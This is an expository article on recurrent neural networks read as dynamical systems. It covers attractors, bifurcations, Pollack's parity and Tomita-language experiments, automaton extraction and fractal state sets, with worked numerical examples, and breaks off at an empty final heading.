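# Recurrent Neural Networks as Dynamical Systems: Attractors, Counting and Automaton Extraction

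## Recurrent networks, automata and the vocabulary of dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network takes its own activity at one step as part of its input at the next, which gives it a memory of the sequence so far. The vector of recurrent activations at one moment is the network's state, and the set of all values this vector can take is its state space. If each activation lies between 0 and 1, the state space of a two-unit network is a square and that of a three-unit network is a cube. Each symbol the network reads moves the state from one point in this space to another.

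In the 1990s researchers began to explain trained networks by the geometry of that movement, that is, by where the activity settles, what it oscillates around and how each symbol shifts it. A rival approach, sometimes used by the same researchers, replaced the continuous space with a short table of discrete states. Both approaches are still in use. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how a network comes to solve a task for inputs of any length. They described dynamical systems as a common way to interpret recurrent networks, but chose finite automata because they were interested in algorithms.

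### One map for each symbol

The best-known early design is the simple recurrent network, or SRN, which Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described. After each step the network copies the activations of its hidden units, one for one, into a set of "context units". At the next step the hidden units receive that copy together with the new symbol. In symbols:

s_i(t) = σ( Σ_j W_ij s_j(t−1) + Σ_k V_ik u_k(t) + b_i )

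Here s_i(t) is the activation of hidden unit i after step t, u_k(t) is the activation of input unit k, W and V hold the trainable weights, and b_i is a constant called the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another layer of weights computes an output from the state.

A second-order network multiplies state and input together where the SRN adds them:

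s_i(t) = σ( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk s_j(t−1) u_k(t) + b_i )

The difference is easiest to see with the input symbol held fixed. Each symbol usually has its own input unit, which is 1 when that symbol arrives and 0 otherwise. In the SRN, the input sum then reduces to one constant per hidden unit, and reading the symbol a applies the map f_a(s) = σ(W s + v_a + b). Changing the symbol changes v_a but not W. In the second-order network, each symbol selects its own matrix, and the map is f_a(s) = σ(W_a s + b). In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues favored the second-order network because a product of state and input has the same form as an entry in an automaton's table, where a state and a symbol determine the next state. In their preliminary comparisons, additive networks converged less often and took longer.

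A recurrent network amounts to a collection of maps from its state space to itself, with one map f_s for each input symbol s. A string gives the order in which the maps are applied, so the network processes abb by applying f_a once and then f_b twice. A discrete-time dynamical system is a state space with a rule that carries each state to the next. While the input symbol stays the same, the network is therefore an ordinary dynamical system, and Tino, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed it as a set of such systems, one for each symbol. The same idea underlies the "dynamical recognizers" in Pollack's *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (1991).

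### Two languages with known answers

A formal language is a set of strings. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and either accepts or rejects it. The automaton has a finite set of states, including one start state and a subset of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

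Odd parity is a regular language. It contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, such as 1, 001 and 10110, and its automaton needs two states:

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd |
| odd (accepting) | odd | even |

The table works for strings of any length because the only thing that matters about the earlier symbols is whether they contain an even or odd number of 1s.

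The language a^n b^n consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton accepts exactly these strings. Suppose one with k states did. Among the k + 1 strings a, aa, aaa, up to k + 1 a's, at least two must lead to the same state, say those with i and j a's. The automaton behaves identically from then on, so since it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language.

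This language belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages. Their grammars consist of rules that each replace a single variable, whatever surrounds it. Two rules are enough here, one replacing S with ab and the other replacing S with aSb. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton that can push symbols onto an unlimited stack and pop them off. Wiles and Elman (1995) point out in *Learning to count without a counter* that a^n b^n requires only a counter with no upper limit, rather than a full stack.

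Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, concede that recurrent networks may not be the best tools for learning regular grammars. They used these grammars as a test bed because the task requires a network to hold information for an indefinite time and the input needs no preprocessing. Giles and colleagues give a similar reason for using formal languages, which supplied benchmarks with strings of any length when theory offered little guidance about what recurrent networks could compute.

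The larger attraction was that researchers already knew the right answer. Wiles and Elman's stated strategy was to train a network on a task with a known computational solution, then analyze the network to see whether it had found that solution or another. Elman's first experiment had already given a reason to do this analysis. He trained an SRN with two hidden units to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000, where every third bit was 1 exactly when the two before it differed. After 600 passes, the prediction error dropped at every third bit, as expected. One hidden unit responded to runs of identical bits and the other to alternation. A feedforward network that receives both bits at once solves the same problem differently.

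Knowing the correct answers also makes it possible to test a network properly. Pollack notes that infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of examples, so a perfect score on the training strings is weak evidence that the network has learned the intended language. The network must also correctly classify strings much longer than any it has seen, and whether it can do so depends on how its maps behave when applied repeatedly.

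### Fixed points, slopes and cycles in one unit

The smallest network that shows this is a single unit that receives its own previous value. While the input symbol stays the same, its contribution is constant, so Wiles and Elman add it to the bias. The unit's value then follows the map x → σ(wx + b).

A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. With w = 10 and b = −5, the values in their illustration, the fixed points are the solutions of x = σ(10x − 5), which are about 0.007, exactly 0.5 and about 0.993. If the unit starts at 0.6, the weighted sum is 10 × 0.6 − 5 = 1, and the next state is σ(1) = 0.731. The following states are 0.910, 0.984, 0.992 and 0.993, where the unit stays. A start at 0.4 gives the mirror-image sequence 0.269, 0.090, 0.016, 0.008, 0.007. The two outer fixed points are stable, meaning that nearby states approach them. The middle one is unstable, meaning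 that nearby states move away from it.

A fixed point is stable if the slope of the map there lies between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is larger than 1 in absolute value. The derivative of σ(wx + b) is w·σ·(1 − σ), and since output equals input at a fixed point, the slope there is w·x·(1 − x). At 0.5 the slope is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so a small deviation grows about two and a half times per step. For example, a start at 0.51 leads to 0.525 and then to 0.562. At the outer points the slope is about 0.07, so a small deviation shrinks to about 7% of its size in one step.

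Since x(1 − x) never exceeds one quarter, a unit whose weight is between −4 and 4 always has a slope between −1 and 1. Every step brings any two states closer together, so the unit has a single fixed point that attracts all states. Tino, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks*, observe similar behavior in untrained networks, where small random weights send all states to one attractor. To keep two alternatives apart indefinitely, such a network has to acquire more attractors as it learns.

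Negative weights produce oscillation. With w = −3 and b = 1.5, the curve falls from left to right, so output equals input only at 0.5, where the slope is −3 × 0.25 = −0.75. Starting from 0.9, the unit goes to 0.231, 0.691, 0.360, 0.603, 0.423 and 0.557. Each step crosses 0.5 because the slope is negative, and ends closer to it because the slope is smaller than 1 in size. The ratio of each distance from 0.5 to the previous one approaches 0.75.

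Now make the weight steeper, with w = −10 and b = 5. The fixed point at 0.5 has slope −2.5 and repels. From 0.6 the unit goes to 0.269, 0.910, 0.016, 0.992, 0.007 and 0.993, and from then on it alternates between the last two values. This is a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach. Each of its two points is a fixed point of the map applied twice, and the slope of that doubled map is the product of the slopes at the two points, about 0.005, so the cycle is stable by the same rule. (Wiles and Elman write that a negative weight leaves "fixed points as before". For a single unit that cannot be right, since a falling curve has only one.)

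With several units, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's current value. Its eigenvalues play the role of the slope, and a real eigenvalue is the factor by which the map multiplies small deviations along one direction. For example, a network could consist of two of the units above with no connection between them, x with w = 10 and b = −5, and y with w = −3 and b = 1.5. At the fixed point (0.5, 0.5), the eigenvalues are 2.5 and −0.75, so deviations in x grow while deviations in y flip sign and shrink. A fixed point with both growing and shrinking directions is called a saddle. The state oscillates into the saddle if x starts at exactly 0.5. If x starts slightly above or below 0.5, the state first gets closer to the saddle in y, then moves away toward x = 0.993 or x = 0.007.

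Connections between the units tilt these directions and can produce pairs of complex eigenvalues, which make the state rotate as it approaches the point or moves away from it. Whether the eigenvalues are real or complex, the point attracts if all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, repels if all are larger, and is a saddle if some are smaller and others larger.

### A finite table or a continuous motion

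Two of these one-unit maps are enough to compute parity. The symbol 0 applies σ(10x − 5), the symbol 1 applies σ(−10x + 5), and the string is classified as having an odd number of 1s if x ends above 0.5. Starting from x = 0.1, the string 1011 takes the unit through 0.982, 0.992, 0.007 and 0.993, so it is correctly classified as odd.

An SRN with one hidden unit cannot do this. The maps for its two input symbols share the weight w, so both rise or both fall, but parity needs a rising map to hold the state and a falling map to swap it. A second-order unit can do it if the bias also depends on the symbol, as in Pollack's networks. Forcada (2002) reports the general result in the survey *Neural Networks*. If the output is simply one of the state units, second-order networks can reproduce every finite automaton, but additive networks cannot. A separate output layer like Elman's lets additive networks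 do so too, but it spreads some automaton states over several units.

For the parity unit, the finite table is exact. States below 0.5 count as even and states above it as odd. The map for 0 keeps a state in its half and the map for 1 moves it to the other half, so the two-row table gives the unit's answer on a string of any length. Forcada turns this into a definition. A network behaves as a finite automaton if each automaton state can have its own non-overlapping region of the state space, such that every symbol takes every point in a region to the region the table specifies. The starting state and outputs must also match. In the example, only the point 0.5 belongs to neither region, since both maps leave it unchanged. It is also the default starting value in both Elman's and Pollack's networks.

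Features of the automaton's transition table correspond to features of the network's dynamics. The parity automaton stays in its current state when it reads 0, and the map for 0 has two stable fixed points. It switches states when it reads 1, and the map for 1 has a limit cycle of period 2. Tino and colleagues found this correspondence in trained second-order networks that reproduced their automata exactly. In a network with two recurrent units, trained on a three-state machine, states that a symbol left unchanged appeared as attracting fixed points, and a pair of states that a symbol swapped appeared as an attracting cycle of period 2. A five-state cycle in another machine became an attracting cycle of period 5. Van Rossem and Saxe observed how such a table forms. Their networks, trained on short parity strings, answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, and began to generalize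 once their distinct hidden states had merged into a finite set.

Any finite table for the language a^n b^n fails beyond some n. The unit with w = −3 takes a new value at every step, and its distance from 0.5 depends on how many steps it has made. A finite table must treat some of these values as the same state, which loses information needed for the count. Wiles and Elman found an oscillation of roughly this kind in a network that had learned to count. However, the distance shrinks by about a quarter per step and is around three millionths after forty steps, so with any rounding or noise the unit has only finitely many distinguishable states. A trained network might therefore be better described by its continuous motion or by a finite table of states, and the better choice may differ between short and long strings.

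## How Pollack's network learned parity through a bifurcation

The two maps that computed parity in one unit had weights picked by hand. Pollack instead trained a network to find such maps from examples, and saved its weights after every epoch, or pass through the training strings. From these saved weights, he found that between two consecutive epochs the network became able to handle strings of any length.

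### An automaton with a continuous state space

Pollack first generalized the finite automaton. His dynamical recognizer has four parts:

- a state space Z, which is a region of k-dimensional space, with one exact point z(0) as the starting state
- a finite alphabet Σ
- a "dynamic" Ω, which contains one transformation ω_a of the space Z into itself for each symbol a
- a decision function G, which assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to each state

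The recognizer accepts the string a_1 a_2 … a_n if G(ω_{a_n}(… ω_{a_2}(ω_{a_1}(z(0))) …)) = 1. Pollack assumes that G is a simple cut, such as a plane or a convex region, and that each transformation is linear or close to linear. Without some limit on these functions, the definition would be empty, because a G as powerful as a general-purpose computer could do all the computation alone.

Every finite automaton is a special case of a recognizer. We can represent each of the automaton's k states by a vector with a 1 in that state's position and 0s elsewhere. Each symbol then applies a matrix that moves the 1 according to the transition table, and G checks whether the 1 is in an accepting position. For parity, even is (1, 0) and odd is (0, 1). The symbol 0 leaves the vector unchanged and the symbol 1 swaps its entries. The swapping matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the −1 produces the alternation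 because it flips the sign of the difference between the entries. A recognizer can also accept languages that no finite automaton can, because its definition allows infinitely many reachable states.

### A network whose state sets its weights

Pollack's trainable version of this object is the sequential cascaded network. It has two parts. The function network receives the current symbol and computes the next state. The context network receives the previous state and computes the weights that the function network uses for that one step:

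w_ij(t) = Σ_k w_ijk z_k(t−1)

z_i(t) = σ( Σ_j w_ij(t) y_j(t) )

Here y_j(t) is the input, z_i(t) is an output of the function network, and only the numbers w_ijk are trainable. Substituting the first line into the second gives the second-order network.

The parity version took one input bit and a constant bias. Its three outputs were two state units and one "accept" unit, so the function network had 3 × 2 = 6 weights. The context network computed each of these weights from the two state values and a bias, which required 6 × 3 = 18 trainable weights. Only the two state units fed back, so the accept unit depended on the previous state and the last symbol.

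Training such a network raises a difficulty. The examples give a target for the accept unit at the end of each string, but nobody knows what the state units should be doing. If their error simply counts as zero, their weights never change. The standard remedy was to unroll the network over the whole string and send the error back through every step, which Pollack thought had had only modest success. His "backspace trick" unrolls a single step. Suppose a string ends at step n with target d. The error signal at the accept unit a is

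δ = (z_a(n) − d) · z_a(n) · (1 − z_a(n))

and it corrects the accept unit's own weights directly. The chain rule then gives the effect of each earlier state value on the error E:

∂E/∂z_k(n−1) = δ Σ_j w_ajk y_j(n)

Training adjusts the state units' weights to reduce this error, treating the earlier state z(n−2) as fixed. The correction from any string therefore reaches back only to its last two symbols. The procedure does not refer to long strings or to what happens when a symbol repeats indefinitely.

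### Epochs 84 and 85

The training set had 13 strings of at most five symbols, seven with odd parity and six with even. The longest run of 1s was three. After about 200 epochs the network correctly classified much longer strings, but Pollack wanted to know whether it computed parity "in the limit". He tested the saved networks on long runs of 1s, which were most likely to expose a fault because every 1 changes the parity. The correct response to such a run alternates with each symbol.

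Early in training, the network gave the same response to every run longer than a single 1. Between epochs 60 and 80 it got better at telling short runs apart, and it went on to separate the whole training set. At epoch 84, however, its responses still converged to a single value, about 0.6, as runs grew longer. At epoch 85, its responses to long runs settled into alternating between two values. The gap between these values was small at first, but a little more training made it wide enough for a threshold to separate them.

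Pollack had expected the network just to learn exclusive-or, the function that returns 1 when state and input differ, and to apply it repeatedly. This fails because training usually stops at a tolerance of 20%, with outputs above 0.8 counting as 1 and outputs below 0.2 as 0. For example, the one-unit map x → σ(wx + b) with w = −2.77 and b = 1.39 sends 0 to 0.8 and 1 to 0.2, which barely meets the tolerance for swapping 0 and 1. The next step then starts from 0.8 instead of 1, so repeated 1s take the unit from 0 through 0.8, 0.303, 0.633, 0.409 and 0.563, and closer and closer to 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 classifies short runs correctly, but long odd and even runs become indistinguishable.

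### A slope of −1

The same unit shows where the two-step cycle comes from. If b = −w/2, the map is x → σ(w(x − 0.5)). It has a fixed point at 0.5 whatever the weight, and the slope there is w/4. For negative w, any two-step cycle must consist of two points at equal distances on either side of 0.5, because the curve is symmetric about that point. If D is the gap between them, the requirement that each point maps to the other becomes

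D = tanh( |w| D / 4 )

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. As D increases from zero, the right-hand side therefore starts with slope |w|/4 and then flattens. If |w|/4 is at most 1, the right-hand side stays below D and the only solution is D = 0, so there is no cycle. If |w|/4 is greater than 1, the right-hand side starts above D but is below it by D = 1, because it never reaches 1. The two must therefore be equal at some D between 0 and 1, and that solution corresponds to the cycle.

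The cycle thus appears as w passes −4, where the slope at the fixed point passes −1. This is a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in long-run behavior caused by a small change in a weight. The gap between the cycle's two states starts at zero but grows quickly, at first roughly as ½√(3(|w| − 4)), so a weight of −4.01 already gives a gap of about 0.09. At w = −4.2 the unit alternates between about 0.315 and 0.685. The map applied twice has a slope of about 0.82 at those points, so nearby states approach the cycle. The fixed point at 0.5 still exists, but it now repels nearby states.

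| Weight w | Slope at 0.5 | State after five 1s, starting from 0 | Long-run behavior on 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.8 | −0.95 | 0.704 | settles at 0.5 |
| −4.2 | −1.05 | 0.766 | alternates between 0.315 and 0.685 |
| −5 | −1.25 | 0.863 | alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 |

All three units respond correctly to five 1s, and their responses change gradually down the table, so these responses don't show whether the weight has passed −4.

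In a network with two state units, like Pollack's, a flip bifurcation requires an eigenvalue of the Jacobian to pass −1. Pollack identified the change from plots of the responses rather than from eigenvalues, but a gap that starts small and then widens is expected in a flip bifurcation.

### Whether this is a new form of induction

Pollack calls this a new form of mechanical induction, "induction by phase transition", because the machine is in principle incapable of parity before the transition and capable of it afterwards. He suggests that it is related to sudden insight in human problem-solving and to bursts of rapid change in evolution. He puts this more strongly in a shorter conference version, *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, where he calls the similarity between insight and evolution "much more than coincidence" and says the networks are capable of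 much more complex behavior than hill-climbing.

The discontinuity is real, and it explains why a network can score perfectly on short strings yet fail completely on long ones. The word "induction" is harder to defend, because at epoch 85 the learning procedure took a small step that reduced the error on 13 strings, as it did at every other epoch. A steeper map separates short strings better, so gradient descent makes the map steeper, and the slope happens to pass through −1 along the way. Generalization to all lengths looks like a by-product of this, helped by a network so small that it had few other ways to fit the data. In the journal article's conclusion, Pollack himself describes the learning as hill-climbing on the weights.

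Pollack's phrase "in principle" also overstates the failure. With w = −3.8, the unit approaches 0.5 from alternating sides but never reaches it, so in exact arithmetic a threshold at precisely 0.5 would still give the parity of any run of 1s. The failure comes from rounding and noise, or from a threshold that is slightly off. After a hundred 1s, the state is within about 0.001 of the fixed point, so the network still fails in practice.

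The evidence is also narrow, since the diagram of the transition comes from one training run on one language, and some of the networks Pollack trained on seven other regular languages ended up with much less orderly sets of states. Runs of 1s test only the map for the symbol 1, so they don't show how the map for 0 acquires the two stable fixed points it needs.

### Bifurcations that create stable states

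Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, observe that the work that followed Pollack's concentrated on extracting automata from trained networks. Tino and colleagues treated the network as an automaton and also tracked the fixed points of its maps during training.

Each automaton state that a symbol leaves unchanged needs its own attracting fixed point in that symbol's map. New attracting points usually appeared through a saddle-node bifurcation, which creates an attracting point and a saddle together. In a single unit, this happens where the map's slope is +1. With weight w = 10 and bias b = −3, the curve σ(10x + b) meets the diagonal, where output equals input, only once, close to 1. When b is lowered to about −3.19, the curve also touches the diagonal at x ≈ 0.113. Just below that bias, the touching point splits into an attracting point and a repelling one, which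 is the one-dimensional equivalent of the saddle. The unit now has two attracting points, so it can hold either of two values.

Their test machine had four states, A, B, C and D. The symbol a left each state unchanged, and the symbol b moved the machine to the next one. In a network with two state units, the map for a had one attracting point until epoch 59, when a second appeared. A third appeared at epoch 138 and vanished at epoch 321 because further training had pushed the curves apart again. The trained network had attracting points for A and D only. It still reproduced its training strings perfectly, because they contained at most five a's in a row and its states for B and C took longer than that to drift away. A network with three state units went through bifurcations at epochs 53, 115 and 121, ended with all four attracting points, and generalized correctly.

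So training can destroy a useful attractor as well as create one, and a network can fit its data before going through all the bifurcations it needs. Pollack's network showed the second effect at epoch 84, on a different task and with a different kind of bifurcation.

### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

In Pollack's account the network benefits from its bifurcation, but other work treats bifurcations as a hazard for training because a small change in a weight can move a fixed point a long way. If x = f(x, b), a small change in b moves the fixed point by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − slope), where the slope is that of f with respect to x at the fixed point. This factor is ½ at a slope of −1 and grows without limit as the slope approaches +1.

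In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) proved theorems about this kind of observation for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off. In one dimension, a linear piece z → az + h has its fixed point at h/(1 − a), which goes to infinity as a approaches 1. They proved that when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears in this way, the gradient of the loss becomes infinite. The gradient goes to zero when a fixed point or cycle collides with a switching boundary. It also goes to zero when an eigenvalue of a stable fixed point reaches −1, because in these networks a two-step cycle always hits a boundary at the same time.

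This last case corresponds to Pollack's transition, and it fits poorly with his remark that the network rapidly exploits the change. But the theorem does not cover sigmoid units. In the one-unit map above, the responses to short strings keep improving steadily as w passes −4, so gradient descent has a gradient to follow throughout the transition.

The experiments concern the harmful cases. In a small example with only two trainable weights, the loss jumped whenever the weights crossed a bifurcation curve during training. In a network with 272 parameters, trained on recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron, the loss showed several steep jumps. Eisenmann and colleagues traced one of them to a bifurcation of the first type. The network was already reproducing the neuron's spikes well when its states suddenly diverged to minus infinity. They recommend generalized teacher forcing, which blends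 the network's state during training with a state inferred from the data, and they prove that a suitable blend prevents bifurcations of the first type.

Eisenmann and colleagues credit Kenji Doya with first pointing out, in 1992, that a bifurcation in a single sigmoid unit can make the loss jump. They also cite a study by Ribeiro and colleagues that looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none, so the theorems may not apply to every recurrent network. Where the link does hold, training is unlikely to avoid such jumps entirely, because a network will probably go through several bifurcations between random weights and a solution.

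### States that merge

Van Rossem and Saxe ran a modern version of the parity experiment, training a network with 100 ReLU state units on all strings of up to ten symbols. They used plain gradient descent from small initial weights, without regularization. The loss on longer strings stayed high while the training loss fell, then dropped for all lengths at once.

To find out what had changed, they extracted an automaton after each epoch. They treated two strings as leading to the same state if their activations were closer than 1% of the overall spread. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. States began to merge when the training loss reached zero. The resulting finite automaton had many more than two states, but a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

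Their explanation starts from two strings that should always give the same answer, whatever follows. If the network already answers correctly after one of them, it can correct the other by moving its state toward the first, because nearby states produce similar outputs. To make this precise, they let gradient descent move the two states freely and approximated the outputs around them as linear. The final squared distance between the states is then

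½A + √(¼A² + B²)

B measures how far the correct answers after the two strings ever differ. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data. The distance is zero only if B = 0 and A is negative. Strings that require different answers therefore never merge, and strings that require the same ones merge only under certain conditions, which come to roughly

C < N · G^(n−m)

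N is the number of continuations in the training data, and G is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. The length of the shorter of the two strings is m, the length of the shortest continuation is n, and C is an unknown constant. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side is large when m is large. Mergers should therefore begin among the longer strings and require enough data and small enough initial weights.

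The experiments support this. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output, and mergers occurred only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weight scale, every network fit its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. They found similar behavior on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. The average distance between states never fell during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of the whole set of states shrinking.

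Van Rossem and Saxe's theory can be matched to Pollack's picture on runs of 1s, though it does not mention slopes or cycles. Before Pollack's bifurcation, the network's states after 50, 51 and 52 1s are practically the same, so odd and even runs have merged. After the bifurcation, the states for 50 and 52 still coincide, but the state for 51 is different. The attracting two-step cycle therefore merges only states whose runs have the same parity. Van Rossem and Saxe add a reason why gradient descent should favor this arrangement even in a network with far more weights than the task needs. Their explanation is incomplete because their model treats each pair of states separately, although all the states depend on the same weights. Still, it makes Pollack's "new form of induction" look more ordinary, as a tendency of gradient descent in any smooth, flexible recurrent network that starts with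 small weights and sees enough data.

### Parity without a sigmoid

Many recent sequence models, including Mamba and DeltaNet, have dropped the nonlinearity from the recurrent step because a linear step is much easier to compute in parallel over a long sequence. Their state follows h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + B(x_t), where the matrix A and the vector B depend on the current input. Nonlinear layers then process the result. In the standard versions, the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, and these models fail at parity.

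Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that a linear RNN with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length only if, for some input, the matrix A in at least one layer has an eigenvalue that is not a nonnegative real number. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved this for diagonal matrices. If all eigenvalues are real and nonnegative, a run of 1s makes the state converge or diverge without alternating, and at finite precision the state eventually stops changing. The correct answer keeps alternating, so the output is wrong for some lengths.

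A network with a negative eigenvalue can track parity using a single number. The state starts at 0, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, and an input of 1 applies h → 1 − h, so the state is 0 after an even number of 1s and 1 after an odd number. Grazzi and colleagues trained linear networks with diagonal matrices on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths of 40 to 256. The networks did no better than guessing, but they scored perfectly when their eigenvalues were allowed to range from −1 to 1.

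The map h → 1 − h has a slope of −1, the value at which the sigmoid unit's cycle first appears. A linear unit needs exactly this slope to keep alternating steadily. With a slope of −0.99, the alternation fades to about 8% of its original size after 256 steps, and with a slope beyond −1 it grows without bound. A sigmoid unit with b = −w/2 can use any weight below −4, because its curve flattens, which limits the swing. The flattening also corrects errors. If a disturbance shifts the linear unit from 0 to 0.1, repeated 1s make it keep alternating between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas the sigmoid unit returns to its cycle.

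## Fractal state sets in Pollack's recognizers

After parity, Pollack turned to seven regular languages that Tomita had published in 1982 as a test for a program that learned automata. The program started from a random nine-state automaton, changed it a little at a time and kept the changes that helped. For each language, Tomita listed between 15 and 24 strings, some to accept and the others to reject. Pollack used these lists because researchers who make up their own training data are tempted to keep adjusting it.

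The network had three state units, an accept unit and 32 trainable weights. Pollack trained it ten times on each language, from different random weights, for up to 1,000 epochs. A run counted as successful if the accept unit ended above 0.6 for every string in the language and below 0.4 for every other training string.

| Language | Strings it contains | Successful runs | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
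| 1 | 1* (only 1s) | 100% | 54 |
| 2 | (10)* (repetitions of 10) | 20% | 787 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 70% | 213 |
| 4 | no 000 | 100% | 251 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 80% | 637 |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 0% | – |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* (at most four alternating runs, 0s first) | 50% | 595 |

The star stands for any number of repetitions, including none. In an earlier set of single runs, the network for language 6 did converge, after several restarts and thousands of epochs. The network for language 2 kept accepting 110101010 until Pollack added two more strings to reject.

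A network could fit the training strings without learning the intended language. None of Pollack's networks learned the smallest automaton for its training set, which Tomita had computed. Even the network for language 1 wrongly accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. The correct automaton enters a trap state at the first 0 and never leaves it. To copy this, a network's map for the symbol 1 has to keep two groups of states apart indefinitely, but no 0 in the training strings had more than six 1s after it. Tomita had built the trap state into his program, which gave it an advantage here.

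### Counting states in small cubes

Pollack expected each network's states to form a few clusters, one for each state of some automaton. To count them, he wrote a program that started from the initial state and applied the maps for 0 and 1 to every new state it found. It divided the state space into small cubes and kept only one state per cube, so that rounding errors would not produce spurious states.

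For some networks, the count grew drastically as the cubes shrank, whereas it should stay low if the states form a few tight clusters. Pollack examined language 7 most closely and found a correlation dimension of about 1.4. A set has correlation dimension D if the share of pairs of points closer than r falls in proportion to r^D as r gets smaller. The dimension is 0 for a finite set of points, 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. A value between 1 and 2 suggests a fractal, a set with detail at every scale.

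Plots of the states after all strings of up to ten symbols gave a similar impression. The states for languages 1 and 4 formed the expected clumps, and those for languages 2 and 5 formed narrow "ravines" that Pollack thought could also count as states. The states for languages 3, 6 and 7 formed more intricate patterns, and he described these networks as infinite-state machines in theory.

However, the cube count measures how many different states occur, and two different states may behave identically from then on. The one-unit parity network described earlier reaches a new value at every step, but a two-row table describes it exactly. The count can therefore grow even when the language is regular.

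### Iterated function systems

The plots reminded Pollack of the fractal ferns that the mathematician Michael Barnsley generated with iterated function systems. An iterated function system (IFS) is a finite set of continuous maps from a space to itself, which can be applied in any order. *Probabilistic automatic complexity of finite strings* (2024) gives this definition for compact spaces. Barnsley's definition also requires every map to be a contraction, which brings points closer together by at least a fixed factor.

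A simple example uses two maps on the interval from 0 to 1:

f_0(x) = x/3

f_1(x) = x/3 + 2/3

The first map shrinks the interval into its left third, and the second into its right third. Applying both maps again leaves four intervals of length 1/9, and after n rounds there are 2^n intervals of length 3^(−n). The limit is the Cantor set, which consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size. Its dimension is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63.

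If each map stands for a symbol, a point's position encodes the string that led to it. The last symbol determines which third the point is in, the symbol before that determines which ninth, and so on. Strings that end in the same symbols therefore lead to nearby points.

A recurrent network that reads a finite alphabet has one continuous map per symbol, so it is an iterated function system (IFS) in the broad sense. Pollack made the connection by removing the sigmoid from his network's equation, which leaves maps of the same form as Barnsley's. He concluded that his plots showed fractal attractors, using "attractor" as Barnsley does, to mean the limit set of the whole system.

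The equation alone does not establish this conclusion. The maps x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 also form an IFS, but their limit set is the whole interval. Barnsley's theory also assumes that the maps are contractions, and Blair and Pollack later found that the maps in similar networks they trained were generally not. The evidence that these state sets are fractal therefore comes from the plots and the measured dimension.

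Pollack also suggested that fractal dynamics might depend on multiplying state and input, and that additive networks like Elman's might only settle to a fixed point or cycle. The Cantor set is a counterexample, at least without the sigmoid, because the two maps that generate it have the same slope and differ only in the constant they add. Fractal clusters also appear in untrained networks with random weights.

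### A recognizer for balanced parentheses

Pollack's clearest example of a useful infinite set of states is a recognizer he designed by hand. It accepts strings of correctly matched parentheses, which form a context-free language that no finite automaton recognizes. Its state is one number z, which starts at 1. Each "(" halves z, and each ")" doubles it modulo 2, so a result of 2 becomes 0. The recognizer accepts a string if z ends above 0.75.

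| String | States after each symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | accepted |
| (() | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | rejected, one parenthesis is still open |
|)( | 1/2, 1, 0, 0 | rejected, one parenthesis closed too early |

With d parentheses open, the state z is 2^(−d). If ")" arrives when none is open, z goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, since halving or doubling 0 gives 0. The last string in the table has two parentheses of each kind, so a recognizer that only compared the totals would wrongly accept it.

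The modulo step is important here. Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, conjectures that no recognizer with purely linear maps can accept exactly the balanced strings, because such maps let an early ")" cancel against a later "(". Tabor (2000), in *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks*, describes a version without the modulo operation, in which z can rise to 2. If z ever exceeds 1.5, a separate unit switches on permanently and blocks acceptance.

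The reachable states are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, together with 0. Pollack calls this set fractal because it is self-similar, meaning that halving every number in it gives the same set without the 1. These states let a network count without limit while its activations stay bounded, but the differences between them become tiny as the count grows. If the arithmetic truncates the state to k binary places, the state becomes 0 when k + 1 parentheses are open, and the network can no longer accept the string.

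### Pollack's hypothesis about language classes

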